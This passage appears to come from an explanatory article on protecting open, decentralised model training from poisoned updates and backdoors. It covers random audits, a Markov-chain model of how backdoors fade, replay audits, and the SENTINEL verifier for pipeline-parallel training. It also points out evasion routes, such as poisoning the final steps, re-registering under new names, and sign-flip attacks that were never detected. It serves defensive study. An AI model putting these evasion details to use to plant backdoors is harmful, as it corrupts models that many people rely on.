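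A newer project, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*, relies on loss even more heavily. This 10-billion-parameter model came from a competition on the part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B. From June 2 to August 10, 2026, participants trained challengers to the current best model, and a challenger took over only if it reliably lowered the loss on next-word prediction. Of 2,163 challengers, 203 succeeded. This test keeps out models that predict text worse, but a winning challenger replaces the whole model, so no honest updates dilute any backdoor it contains.

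### Random audits

An auditor who repeats a worker's calculation can detect a poisoned update even if it has no effect on the loss. Repeating every calculation would double the computation, so several proposals repeat only a random sample. If the auditor checks 10% of steps and never makes a mistake, one poisoned step has a 90% chance of going undetected. The chance that 22 poisoned steps all go undetected is 0.9²², or about 10%.

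*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) combines audits with the tendency of backdoors to fade during honest training. The model's owner picks one trainer at random for each step. Planting a backdoor takes τ malicious steps, and the backdoor stops working after π + 1 honest steps in a row.

The analysis uses a Markov chain, a list of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Some states record how far the attacker has got in planting the backdoor, and the others count the honest steps since the last malicious one. Let p be the chance that the next trainer is malicious and q = 1 − p. Once the backdoor works, it lasts on average

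A = (1 − q^(π+1)) / (p · q^(π+1)) steps.

The average wait, W, before the backdoor works again depends on how training responds to partial poisoning. If honest steps leave the attacker's progress intact, W is 1/p. If a single honest step erases all of that progress, W is 1/p^τ. In the long run, the backdoor works A/(A + W) of the time.

If 10% of trainers are malicious, τ = 5 and π = 10, then A is 21.9 steps. The backdoor works 69% of the time when W = 10 and 0.02% of the time when W = 100,000. The theory is therefore of little use for a particular model until someone measures how that model's training responds.

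When an audit catches a poisoned update, the owner discards it and reduces that trainer's chance of selection in later steps. If the owner audits 10% of steps and each audit has a 90% chance of detecting poison, it discards only 9% of poisoned updates. Most of the protection must therefore come from the reduced chance of selection, which pushes malicious trainers' share of the steps toward zero as long as they keep poisoning.

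Seddik and colleagues tested the idea by training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps. Half of the 100 trainers were malicious. Without audits, the trigger worked on 99.5% of images. With audits of 10% of the steps, it worked on 7.2%, ordinary accuracy stayed at about 80%, and training took 2.8% longer. The audits were simulated, using the detection rate (90%) and overhead (30% of a training step) of an earlier method.

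The penalty as described seems too weak to account for this result. Each detection cuts one trainer's selection weight by 20%. The owner would make 1,000 audits and catch roughly 300 poisoned updates, or six per malicious trainer, which would leave each with about a quarter of its original weight. Malicious trainers would then still perform about a fifth of the steps. The backdoor would work more than 95% of the time under the team's formula with its measured values (τ = 2 and π = 27). The formula rests on the pessimistic assumption that one malicious step fully restores a fading backdoor, which may explain part of the gap. The simulation may also have penalised malicious trainers as a group.

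Open language-model training also departs from the assumptions behind the theory:

- **One trainer per step.** Covenant-72B averaged about 17 updates in each round, so a malicious update always arrived together with honest ones.
- **A hidden end date.** An attacker who knows when training will stop can poison the last steps, leaving no time for the backdoor to fade. Workers in an open run need the learning-rate schedule, which gives away roughly when the run will end.
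- **Lasting identities.** A penalty means little if a trainer can register again under a new name.

The audit must also keep workers from knowing in advance which steps will be checked, since a worker that knew could behave honestly only in those steps. In *OVIG* (2026), the worker must publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its records without revealing them, before a random draw selects the steps.

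Repeating a calculation may also require repeating the steps before it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model for 100 steps and deliberately included two false reports and one skipped update. A random audit replayed 34 steps before rejecting the run, taking 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. In related tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, 2,100 replayed steps matched the originals bit for bit, so rounding differences need not prevent such audits when the auditor can reproduce the conditions of the original run.

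Auditing one Covenant-72B update would mean repeating 30 training steps, which would take about 20 minutes on eight B200 GPUs. The auditor would also need the worker's optimiser state and its private store of unsent entries. Checking 10% of updates would require nearly as much hardware as two workers use.

### When each machine holds only some of the layers

Few volunteers own eight B200 GPUs. To admit smaller machines, a project can use pipeline parallelism, a form of model parallelism that splits the network into groups of layers called stages. Several workers usually run copies of each stage. A worker receives the previous stage's output for a batch of text, applies its own layers and passes the result on. Gradients then travel back through the stages.

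*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this design needs its own defences. A corrupted worker can do damage before the server averages any updates, because its output goes straight into another worker's calculation. The error can grow as it passes through later layers, so an honest worker further along may appear to be the source. Testing how a complete update affects the loss would not work, since no worker produces a complete update.

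SENTINEL places a trusted machine, called a verifier, between each pair of stages. The verifier keeps a running average of the vectors that pass through it:

m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · h(t),

where h(t) is the average output of the workers in that stage. It measures how far each worker's vector lies from the running average in four ways, such as the share of entries with the opposite sign. The limits come from recent deviations. The verifier flags a worker whose deviation differs from the median by more than a set multiple of the gap between the upper and lower quartiles. A worker that collects five violations is out, though 100 clean steps in a row cancel one. When the verifier flags a worker, it warns the later stages so that they don't blame honest workers for the same batch.

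In the main tests, 128 workers trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. A quarter of the workers in every stage were malicious, and a quarter of those attacked at any one time.

| Attack | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Random numbers in place of outputs | 100% | 3.827 | 7.778 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.826 | 10.157 |
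| Gradients with subtle noise | 79% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Gradients with 10% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.982 | 3.994 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues stress that the attacks it missed did limited harm, and they prove that the error from undetected workers is at most proportional to the detection limit. Flipping a tenth of the signs still raised the loss by 0.16, which corresponds to an 18% increase in perplexity. In a test with a four-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 0.05 higher than without an attack.

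These results depend on trusted machines. Every message between stages goes through a trusted verifier, honest workers run the first and last layers, and only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 steps, while the verifiers establish what is normal. A project that nobody controls would have to decide who runs these trusted machines. SENTINEL also relies on other defences, such as Krum, to protect the averaging of parameter gradients among copies of a stage.

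SENTINEL requires an honest majority in each stage, which is harder to ensure than an honest majority overall. The experiments fixed the share of attackers in every stage, at a quarter in the main tests and three in eight in many of the others. If a quarter of the 128 workers were malicious and the operator assigned all 128 at random to 16 stages of eight, at least one stage would have four or more malicious workers in over 80% of cases. Larger stages would reduce this risk but require more workers. All the attacks tested aimed to disrupt training, so the results do not show whether SENTINEL can detect a worker that plants a backdoor.
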